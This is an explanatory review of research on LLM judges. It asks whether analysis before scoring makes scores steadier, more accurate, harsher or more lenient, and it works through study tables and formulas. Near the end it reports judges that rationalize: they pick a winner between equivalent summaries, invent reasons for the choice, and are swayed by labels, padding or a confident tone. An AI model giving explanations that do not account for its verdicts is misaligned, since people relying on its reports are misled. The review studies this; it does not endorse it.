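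Analysis before scoring could lower consistency in two ways. It could make the scores vary more, or it could bring the two answers' average scores closer together, so that the same amount of noise changes the winner more often. The published averages don't distinguish these possibilities, but the standard deviation of each answer's ten scores would. Anyone who has kept the scores from repeated runs can calculate it.

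The finding for judges that pick an answer is easier to interpret because the verdict is their whole output, but it is less relevant to someone who wants a numeric score.

### Reruns at temperature 0

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested a hosted judge, GPT-4.1, at temperature 0. GPT-4.1 compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 difficult prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, and Yorke averaged the two verdicts into a win, tie or loss for GPT-4.1 mini.

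Yorke used four judge prompts, with either Arena-Hard's own criteria or a set that puts accuracy first, and with or without a statement that the task was coding assistance. Each prompt had one version that asked for reasoning before the verdict and another that asked for only the verdict label. Yorke then reran all eight setups unchanged. The table shows how often the outcome changed.

| Criteria | Coding description | Reasoning first: outcomes changed (%) | Label only: outcomes changed (%) |
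|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard's | No | 21.2 | 5.6 |
| Arena-Hard's | Yes | 17.7 | 7.0 |
| Accuracy first | No | 19.3 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy first | Yes | 19.3 | 3.4 |

With reasoning, roughly a fifth of the outcomes changed on a rerun. With the label alone, at most 7% did.

For Arena-Hard's criteria, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because only the version with reasoning also tells the judge to write its own answer first, compare the other answers with it and correct any mistakes. The two accuracy-first prompts are much more alike. Apart from the request for an analysis, the label-only version omits only a sentence about how to weigh helpfulness and safety. The difference in stability was largest between these two prompts, so the analysis itself probably caused much of the instability.

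The label-only judge also declared many more ties, 41% to 53% of outcomes compared with 18% to 21%. A rough calculation suggests that the extra ties don't explain its steadiness, even though a judge that called every pair a tie would never change its verdict. If the remaining outcomes split evenly between wins and losses, and all outcomes were shuffled at random among the prompts, 63% would change from run to run with Arena-Hard's criteria and reasoning, and 65% with the label alone. Chance would therefore make the two judges about equally unstable, but their actual rates were 21.2% and 5.6%. The label-only judge may still call a tie wherever a choice is difficult, in which case its verdicts would be steady partly because it makes fewer fine distinctions.

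Most of the changes were on prompts where the two models scored close together. With Arena-Hard's criteria and reasoning, the outcome changed for 43% of the prompts that were an exact tie in another run, but for about 5% of those with a large margin. The win switched from one model to the other on 2% of the prompts. Yorke chose the two models because their overall results were nearly equal, so these rates would probably be lower for models that differ more.

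Because the changes went in both directions, they hardly affected the overall score. In three runs, the judge with Arena-Hard's criteria and reasoning gave GPT-4.1 mini 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 points out of 100. The unstable verdicts may not matter to someone who needs only the overall score, but they do matter to someone who uses each verdict to train a model or flag a bad answer.

One programming task shows what an unstable verdict can mean. Yorke ran both models' programs on three examples from the task. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three, and o3-mini's passed them all. In May 2026, the judge with the standard prompt gave a decisive win to the program that failed. When Yorke repeated the test in August, the same prompt favored the program that worked. (The model behind the name "GPT-4.1" may have changed in between.)

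### Why a longer reply has more chances to diverge

Each extra token is another opportunity for the rounding differences on a hosted service to change the reply, even at temperature 0.

If every token had an independent 0.1% chance of changing, a five-token reply would differ between two runs about 0.5% of the time, and a 500-token analysis would differ 39% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). In practice, some tokens are more likely to change than others, and many changes would be harmless, such as "correct" in place of "right". But after any change, the judge generates the rest of the analysis from different text and may emphasize another strength or weakness.

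Li and colleagues publish analyses that show how much a judge's reasoning can vary between runs, though these runs were at different temperatures. The question was how likely two dice are to add up to at least 3. The right answer is 35/36, but one model had answered 1/3 and the other 1. At temperature 0.01, the judge, a smaller Qwen model, wrote that both answers were wrong and that the second had the better reasoning. At temperature 3, it incorrectly wrote that the second model had reached the correct result. It chose the second answer both times, so a verdict between two answers can stay the same even when the analyses disagree. A score out of ten, however, might well go up if the judge's analysis treats a wrong answer as correct.

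*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports further, weaker evidence in the same direction. One prompt asked only for a verdict, while another told the judge to think step by step and then give exactly one verdict. The step-by-step prompt generally produced more flips. But the study tested it on only ten questions, and the judges may not have written out any steps, since the prompt asked for a single verdict.

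### A study that found more consistency with explanations

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, report that removing explanations generally makes judges less consistent. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had thirteen models compare every pair of answers. The six answers came from six models of different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set.

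The study's main measure of inconsistency was how often the judge's verdict on a pair of answers changed when their order was swapped. It did not involve rerunning an identical call.

The judges wrote an explanation before the verdict in the main experiment, but gave only the verdict in a follow-up. Without explanations, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent on the easy set and seven did on the hard set. The average share of mismatched pairs rose from 14.7% to 16.6% on the easy set and from 41.3% to 43.6% on the hard set.

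These averages hide large differences between judges. Without an explanation, Qwen3-30B's mismatches on the hard set rose from 41.3% to 64.9%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 46.7% to 34.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's hardly changed on that set, perhaps because it reasons before replying even when the prompt asks for no explanation. The same may apply to DeepSeek-R1.

A mismatch can come from random variation or from a preference for one position, such as the first answer. If random variation caused most mismatches, they should become more frequent as the temperature rises. But when Feng and colleagues tested two smaller Qwen models on the hard set, Qwen3-4B's mismatch rate stayed at about 38% at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, and Qwen3-30B's stayed between 40% and 42%. A preference for one position must therefore have caused most of the mismatches.

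An explanation can reduce this order effect and still make a judge less repeatable. For example, a judge might always pick the first answer when it gives only a verdict. Its choice would be the same on every rerun but would change whenever the answers were swapped. If writing an explanation first led it to pick the better answer 80% of the time in either order, any two runs would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). That is down from 100% for runs in the same order and up from zero for runs in opposite orders.

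Feng and colleagues also measured a third kind of consistency, between formats. They had each judge score the answers separately and checked whether it gave the higher score to the answer it preferred in a direct comparison. Without explanations, the two formats agreed less often for nine of the thirteen judges on the easy set, but more often for nine of the thirteen on the hard set.

| Study | What differs between the two judgments | With an analysis, judges were |
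|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Only the random seed | Less consistent in 36 of 36 comparisons |
| Yorke | Nothing | Less consistent in 4 of 4 comparisons |
| Feng and colleagues | The order of the answers | More consistent for 10 of 13 judges (easy set) and 7 of 13 (hard set) |
| Feng and colleagues | Separate scores or a direct comparison | More consistent for 9 of 13 judges (easy set) and 4 of 13 (hard set) |

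The studies therefore conflict mostly because they use different definitions. The first two rows are the relevant evidence on run-to-run variance, and they agree. Feng and colleagues' results matter for comparing pairs of answers, but not for scoring one text at a time, where there is no order to reverse.

The studies differ in other ways, and three judges are too few to show that analysis always adds noise. To test whether it does for a particular judge, one could run each order several times, with and without the analysis. The variation within each order would be the run-to-run noise, and the difference between the orders' averages would be the position effect.

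### Judges that reason in hidden text

Most of the evidence above comes from models that reason only when prompted to. In one test of a model with hidden reasoning, Feng and colleagues ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort, changing nothing else. Its consistency improved somewhat at higher settings. They again measured consistency by reversing the order of the answers or checking whether all the preferences fit into one ranking, so the test doesn't show whether extra reasoning reduces variance between repeated scores.

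In Haldar and Hockenmaier's study, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, scored more consistently between runs than Llama on most tasks. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the models also differ in size, age and training. The researchers also tried prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and found no gain in reliability, though such a prompt may not change much in a model that already reasons by default.

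A better test would use a model whose hidden reasoning can be turned off, have it score the same texts many times with reasoning on and off, and compare the standard deviations of the scores. The prompt and temperature would stay the same. The number of texts matters as much as the number of runs, since a few difficult texts can account for most of the variation between runs.

### Lowering the temperature

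Some methods reduce noise more reliably than asking for an analysis. The simplest is to set the temperature to 0, where the service allows it. In Sunkavalli's study, this removed 38% to 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge, though a cap on reply length left those judges little room for an analysis.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. One question still had a flip rate of 50%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* attributes the remaining flips to the hosted service. But the order of the answers also varied at random, so a judge that always preferred the first answer could flip in half of the runs for that reason alone.

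Analysis before scoring can affect consistency even at a low temperature. At temperature 0.01, Gemma's consistency when scoring MMLU-Pro answers was 0.98 with the direct prompt and 0.91 with the reasoning prompt. In Yorke's study, all the instability occurred at temperature 0.

Haldar and Hockenmaier's figures give little support to their warning that turning off random sampling makes judges less accurate. On factual consistency, Qwen3's accuracy was 79.4% on average with sampling and 79.2% without it, and the differences for Llama and DeepSeek-R1 were 0.7 and 0.5 points. None of these differences was larger than the standard deviation between single runs. The more serious limitation of turning off sampling is that the score no longer varies between runs, so readers can't see how uncertain the judge is.

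### Averaging several runs

Averaging reduces random error but not the offset, so the average of *k* independent runs has an expected squared error of

offset² + variance / *k*

For a judge with an offset of 0.6 points and a run-to-run variance of 0.25, this gives:

| Runs averaged | Offset² | Variance / *k* | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
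| 25 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Five runs remove most of the error that averaging can remove. The next twenty lower the squared error by only 0.04, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.36. If a judge also consistently scored particular texts too high or too low, that would add more error that averaging can't reduce. Sunkavalli found this limit in practice. Averaging made the judges' scores more repeatable, but on three of the four sets of English essays they were still less accurate than a second trained rater's.

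By the same formula, if writing an analysis raised the variance from 0.25 to 0.40, a user would need eight analysis-first runs to get an average as steady as that of five score-only runs. Each analysis-first run would also be longer and more expensive.

How many runs are enough depends on the judge. Let *ρ* be the share of the variance in single scores that reflects differences between texts instead of noise. For an average of *k* runs, this share rises to

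*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, *ρ* was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. By this formula, three runs would bring GPT-4o-mini to 0.80, and two would bring GPT-4.1-mini to 0.87. Sunkavalli's judges reached 0.80 with one or two runs.

Verdicts between closely matched answers need more runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. On average, 3 runs were enough for 90% agreement with it and 11 for 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. The paper therefore suggests starting with 5 to 10 runs and adding more only where the verdict is close.

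A majority vote can improve accuracy as well as consistency. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that the majority of three runs agreed with the human labels more often than a typical single run did. Accuracy rose from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3.

Averaging works only if the runs differ. At temperature 0, a judge may return the same score five times, and the average will be that score. It is usually better to leave the temperature above 0 when averaging several runs and to lower it when only one run is possible.

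### Keeping part of the analysis fixed

Some of the variation between analyses comes from the judge's choice of criteria. It may give the most weight to accuracy in one run and to style in the next. Feng and colleagues had each judge write a rubric once per question and use it for every pair of answers. This reduced mismatches between verdicts when the answers were shown in opposite orders by 16.1%. The number of verdicts that would have to change for a judge's preferences to form a consistent ranking also fell by 11.0%.

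They did not rerun identical calls, but reusing one rubric should also reduce variance between runs, because it removes a choice that the judge would otherwise make again each time. Unlike averaging, it can turn random error into part of the offset, since a judge that writes too strict a rubric will apply it in every run. A person can reduce this risk by checking the rubric before the judge uses it, which is much less work than checking a new analysis for every text.

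## What analysis before scoring does to accuracy and to the direction of error

Writing an analysis before scoring could make a judge's scores vary more from run to run and still bring them closer to the human reference on average. The evidence favors analysis more for improving accuracy than for reducing variance, especially on tasks where the judge has to check whether something is correct. Few studies have measured how analysis affects the offset.

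### The experiment behind the advice

The advice to always ask ChatGPT "to explain/analyze when rating" goes back at least to Chiang and Lee (2023), *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on news summaries from SummEval and conversational replies from Topical-Chat. Each dataset has human ratings on four dimensions.

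The study compared score-only, score-first and analysis-first prompts with an open prompt. The open prompt asked a question, such as how coherent the text was, and let the model choose the form of its reply. The score-only prompt ended with the words "score only".

For each text, Chiang and Lee averaged the scores from 20 replies. The table gives the correlations between these averages and the human ratings.

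| Dimension | Score only | Open | Score first | Analysis first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: coherence | .344 | .460 | .557 | .635 |
| Summaries: consistency | .328 | .476 | .473 | .537 |
| Summaries: fluency | .361 | .477 | .451 | .479 |
| Summaries: relevance | .353 | .324 | .509 | .444 |
| Replies: naturalness | .408 | .464 | .524 | .573 |
| Replies: coherence | .443 | .524 | .477 | .486 |
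| Replies: engagingness | .557 | .611 | .567 | .628 |
| Replies: groundedness | .358 | .563 | .580 | .725 |
| Average | .394 | .487 | .517 | .563 |

Analysis-first had a higher correlation than score-first on seven of the eight dimensions, but most of the differences were small. For the summaries, each order had the higher rank correlation on two of the four dimensions. The published rank correlations for the conversations are identical for the two orders on all four dimensions, which looks like a copying error. Chiang and Lee did not consider either order significantly better, and they suggest averaging scores from both. The original advice was thus to ask for an explanation, either before or after the score.

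### A gain that no analysis can explain

The average correlation was .394 with the score-only prompt, .517 with the score-first prompt, and .563 with the analysis-first prompt. Because a score given first can't depend on the explanation that follows it, nearly three-quarters of the analysis-first prompt's gain over the score-only prompt came from the wording of the prompt.

The result with the open prompt supports the same conclusion. GPT-3.5 mostly answered that prompt with a bare number, as it did with the score-only prompt, but the average correlation still rose to .487. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that will have to explain its rating chooses one that is easier to explain, and that such ratings tend to be closer to human ones. That can't account for the gain with the open prompt, which didn't ask for an explanation. The score-only prompt may simply have been a poor one for this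 model.

Comparing an analysis-first prompt with a score-only one attributes the effects of different wording to the analysis. A score-first prompt that asks for the same reasons is a fairer control.

Averaging 20 replies may also have made analysis look more helpful, because averaging removes most of the run-to-run noise that an analysis can add. Someone who asks for a single score might see a smaller advantage. The correlations also don't measure whether the scores are too high or too low.

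Chiang and Lee also tested a technique that is easy to confuse with analysis before scoring. In G-Eval, an earlier method, the model writes a list of evaluation steps from the task description, and the prompt includes this list each time the model scores a text. The steps are general instructions and don't analyze the particular text. Including the steps raised the correlation for three of the four summary dimensions but lowered it for the fourth, fluency, and for the groundedness of replies.

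### Later tests of the order

*Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (Jia, Komma and colleagues, 2024) compared analysis-first with score-first prompts on conversations between users and an assistant. The judge, a small open model called Falcon-7b-instruct, gave scores from 1 to 5. The paper counted scores up to 3 as "defective" and scores of 4 or 5 as satisfactory, and calculated most of its results from these two classes.

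Analysis-first did better on 12 of 14 measures, which the paper reports as 85%. That figure overstates the evidence, because 12 of the 14 measures, such as precision and recall, are calculated from the same four counts of right and wrong classifications. The analysis-first judge classified 67% of conversations correctly, compared with 59% for the score-first judge. But 59% of the conversations were defective, so the score-first judge did no better than calling every conversation defective. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the human ratings, compared with 0.28 for the analysis-first judge.

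The analysis-first prompt also told the judge to consider the user's goal, the user's feedback and the system's responses, while the other prompt did not. Those instructions might have helped a weak model even if the score had come first.

Analysis before scoring can also reduce agreement with human judgments. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a judge to score hundreds of thousands of short texts from 0 to 2. The original prompt asked for an explanation first, but the paper reports that scores agreed better with human annotations when the prompt asked for the score first. This change also reduced the tokens used per judgment from about 150 to 10. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, judges also more often picked the answer that people preferred when they gave no explanation.

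### Turning hidden reasoning on and off

Models with an optional thinking mode allow a cleaner comparison because the prompt can stay the same. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models with and without thinking. The models saw pairs of answers from RewardBench in both orders and chose the better answer each time, without giving numerical scores. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, first without thinking and then with it.

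| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

Thinking improved the largest model's accuracy by an average of 10.5 points and used less than twice the computation. Combining several replies generated without thinking used three times the computation and improved accuracy by less than one point. Combining replies mostly removes noise, so the larger gain from thinking must come from correcting mistakes that the judge would otherwise repeat.

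Thinking helped most on reasoning questions, where a judge can work through the problem and see which answer is right. Giving the 4B model a reference answer instead of having it think raised its accuracy on these questions from 77.1% to 85.7%, so part of the benefit may come from having an answer to compare with. Thinking hardly helped the two smaller models on safety questions. The 4B model reached 87.7% on these with thinking and no rubric, and 95.3% with a detailed rubric and no thinking. Safety judgments depend on a policy about which requests to refuse, which a judge can't work out by thinking longer.

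*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) describes a similar pattern, based on individual cases. Reasoning helped in mathematics and programming, where the judge had to check intermediate steps. It made little difference for simple factual questions, and it sometimes worsened judgments by introducing irrelevant considerations. Essay grading depends more on weighing several qualities than on checking steps, so the results from mathematics may not apply to it.

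### More reasoning in newer judges

Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, tested newer models on student work at Khan Academy, an education nonprofit. The judges read 900 conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematical reasoning, and made 2,100 yes-or-no decisions about whether the students had met particular criteria. For each level of reasoning effort, the table gives the judges' agreement with the majority decision of three trained raters, measured by Cohen's kappa.

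| Judge | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | .750 | .700 | .743 | .742 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | .756 | .705 | .752 | .763 |
| GPT-5.4 | .701 | .760 | .759 | .763 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .713 | .710 | .782 | .771 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not available | .794 | .788 | .793 |

Across all the models, accuracy rose significantly with reasoning effort, but no step between adjacent levels was significant after correction for multiple tests. Low effort produced almost all of GPT-5.4's gain. High effort added only .003 and raised the cost per 1,000 calls from $3.95 to $6.12. The two smaller GPT models agreed less with the raters at low effort than with no reasoning.

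The name of a reasoning setting can be a poor guide to how much a model reasons. In a sample of calls, Gemini 3 Flash used no reasoning tokens at the low setting, which explains why its accuracy didn't change at that setting. It averaged more reasoning tokens at medium (716) than at high (417), and was slightly more accurate at medium.

Frohn did not report how often each judge was too generous or too strict.

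### When the reasons come first, the scores can move

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, measured how the order of analysis and score changes the average score. They collected 25 sets of dialogues written by a language model, each with at least one problem, such as repetition or a contradiction. Four versions of GPT scored each set ten times on a scale from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), so a higher score was harsher.

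The next table gives the average scores of three of these models with one of the study's two ways of specifying the reply format.

| Judge | Score only | Score first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

For the June version of GPT-4, asking for reasons after the score made almost no difference, but moving them before the score made the judge harsher by 2.08 points. The order had an effect here that the wording of the request can't explain, unlike most of the gain in Chiang and Lee's experiment. The standard deviation of the scores went from 1.11 to 1.22, so the change made the judge harsher without making it steadier. (That figure may also include differences between the sets of dialogues.)

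The November version of GPT-4 didn't follow the pattern, as its average was slightly lower with the reasons first. The reply format mattered more for this model. Its score-only average was 6.74 when the prompt described the format and 8.18 when it gave an example reply.

The prompts also contained rules that favored harsh scores. Under these rules, the judge had to weigh the number of problems more than their impact and not let good aspects offset bad ones. When Chen and colleagues removed the rules and rescored one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the differences between prompts shrank. Perhaps writing the reasons first led the judges to apply the rules more fully. If so, an analysis might make scores more generous when the rules are generous. Reversing the rules could test this.

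The researchers collected no human scores because they considered the task too subjective. The study therefore shows that order can shift the average score by a fifth of the scale, but not which order gave more accurate scores.

### Comparisons that include human scores

In Jia and colleagues' study, analysis before scoring made the judge less harsh. The published rates imply that the score-first judge called nearly 100% of the conversations defective and the analysis-first judge about 76%, compared with 59% for humans. The gap between the judge and humans therefore fell from about 41 percentage points to 17.

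Results for mathematical proofs go in the opposite direction. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on grading competition proofs from 0 to 7. They made a set of 48 solutions by inserting subtle errors into correct proofs, each error meant to lower the grade by a certain number of points. Two experts graded the solutions and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Models without thinking agreed less with the expert grades than their thinking versions did, by 0.05 to 0.20 in weighted kappa. The models without thinking also graded too high, often by more than a point.

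It makes sense that thinking would lower grades here, because a judge that misses an error in a proof will usually score the proof too high. An essay judge that is already too harsh would not benefit in the same way from finding more faults.

After writing an analysis, the dialogue judges in Chen and colleagues' study and the judge in Jia and colleagues' study both gave higher numbers. This made the scores harsher in the first study, where 10 was the worst score, and more lenient in the second, where 5 was the best. A general push toward higher numbers would explain both shifts, but not the proof results, where models gave lower grades when they reasoned. In both studies with human scores, the average moved toward the human reference, from too harsh in one and too generous in the other, but two studies are too few to show that this is usual.

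However, Frohn cites a 2025 study by Yoshida in which two OpenAI reasoning models graded English learners' essays less accurately than GPT-4o mini, which does not reason before replying. The reasoning models were less accurate partly because they tended to give higher scores than the experts did. The models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not be the cause.

### High effort on the rubric panels

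Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether more reasoning changes the offset on a wider range of texts. They reran their three LLM judges at high reasoning effort, with the same texts, rubrics and temperatures. Compared with the main runs, GPT-5.6 Luna used 1.8 times as many reasoning tokens and Gemini 3.8 Flash used 3.0 times as many. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used only 1.2 times as many, probably because its default effort was already close to high.

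The judges still scored too low on six of the seven panels with graded levels. On the seventh, which covered replies that had to use a given fact, Gemini's offset barely changed, going from −0.005 to +0.02 levels.

Analysis before scoring barely changed accuracy. Across all nine panels combined, no judge's accuracy moved by more than half a percentage point. In the 27 comparisons on single panels, accuracy rose in 12 and fell in 15, and only Gemini's 2.5-point gain on the learner essays remained significant after correction for multiple tests. That gain brought Gemini's exact agreement on the essays to about 32%, compared with 51% for a human rater. Where the decision model Jev had made its most confident errors, the judges still repeated them in 97% of their verdicts at high effort, compared with 96% before.

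More reasoning didn't fix the judges' tendency to score too low, as it should have if the cause were hasty reading. The result fits better with causes that reasoning can't remove, such as a rating convention missing from the rubric.

The count of panels shows only whether each offset was negative, so some offsets could have become smaller without changing the count. The study also ran no LLM judge without reasoning, so its results cover only the step from some reasoning to more, while Frohn's GPT-5.4 gained most from the step from none to some. Comparing the same model's offsets with reasoning off and on would measure the effect of that first step.

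### Whether the explanation accounts for the verdict

People also ask for an analysis to learn why a text got its score. Tapwal and colleagues tested how far one can trust such explanations. They had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare pairs of summaries at temperature 0 and choose a winner or declare a tie. The study didn't primarily measure accuracy on a numerical scale.

In most of the tests, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other by the same model, so neither had better content. The researchers changed only the labels for where each summary came from. In one test, they gave false labels and then revealed the true ones. In others, they padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more confident.

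The study compared three procedures. In the basic one, the judge gave a verdict and then an explanation. The second added an instruction to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third was the stricter procedure described earlier, in which the judge scores only from notes it can no longer edit. The ranges in the table cover the five judges.

| | Basic | With criteria | Notes first |
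|---|---|---|---|
| Declared a tie between paraphrases without labels (%) | about 0 | 71–84 | 82–94 |
| Changed the verdict after learning the true labels (%) | 76–85 | 76–82 | 5–22 |
| Shift toward a padded summary (percentage points) | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Shift toward a confident summary (percentage points) | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |

The first row gives a clear example of rationalization. With the basic procedure, the judges almost always picked a winner between two summaries with the same content, then explained why it was better. Any real difference these explanations cited could only have been in wording.

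The second row is harder to interpret. The judges may have changed their verdicts because the labels affected their assessment, or because they treated the new information as a sign that their first answer was wrong. Asking them to reconsider without changing the labels would have separated the two explanations.

Naming criteria made the judges more likely to declare a tie but also more easily swayed by padding and a confident tone. This may not be evidence against analysis before scoring. The published prompt for this procedure lists the verdict before the explanation in the reply, so the judges may have written their reasons after the verdict, as in the basic procedure. Only the third procedure clearly put the written evidence before the verdict.

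Tapwal and colleagues also looked at cases where false labels left the verdict unchanged and measured how much the explanation changed. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

which is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for opposite ones. The average distance was about 0.75 to 0.81. By this formula, the cosine similarity would have to be between −0.5 and −0.62, which is implausibly low for two explanations of the same choice. In the tests with padding and a confident tone, the same measure gave values of only 0.08 to 0.28. The explanations probably did change, but the larger figures are doubtful.

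The models differed more on a second measure, the share of explanations whose wording was closer to a description of the summary that the label favored. This share was about 43% for Mistral-7B, 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, and at most 10% for the other three. For the two susceptible models, a meaningless badge had about as much effect as a label naming the author.

The notes-first procedure was least affected by these influences, partly because it produced so many ties. The study doesn't report confidence intervals or test whether the procedure brings judgments closer to human ones.

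An explanation that matches the score can still be wrong. Jia and colleagues read their dialogue judge's replies and found that reasons written after a score sometimes contradicted it, while analysis written before the score consistently matched it. The judge that wrote its analysis first still misclassified a third of the conversations.
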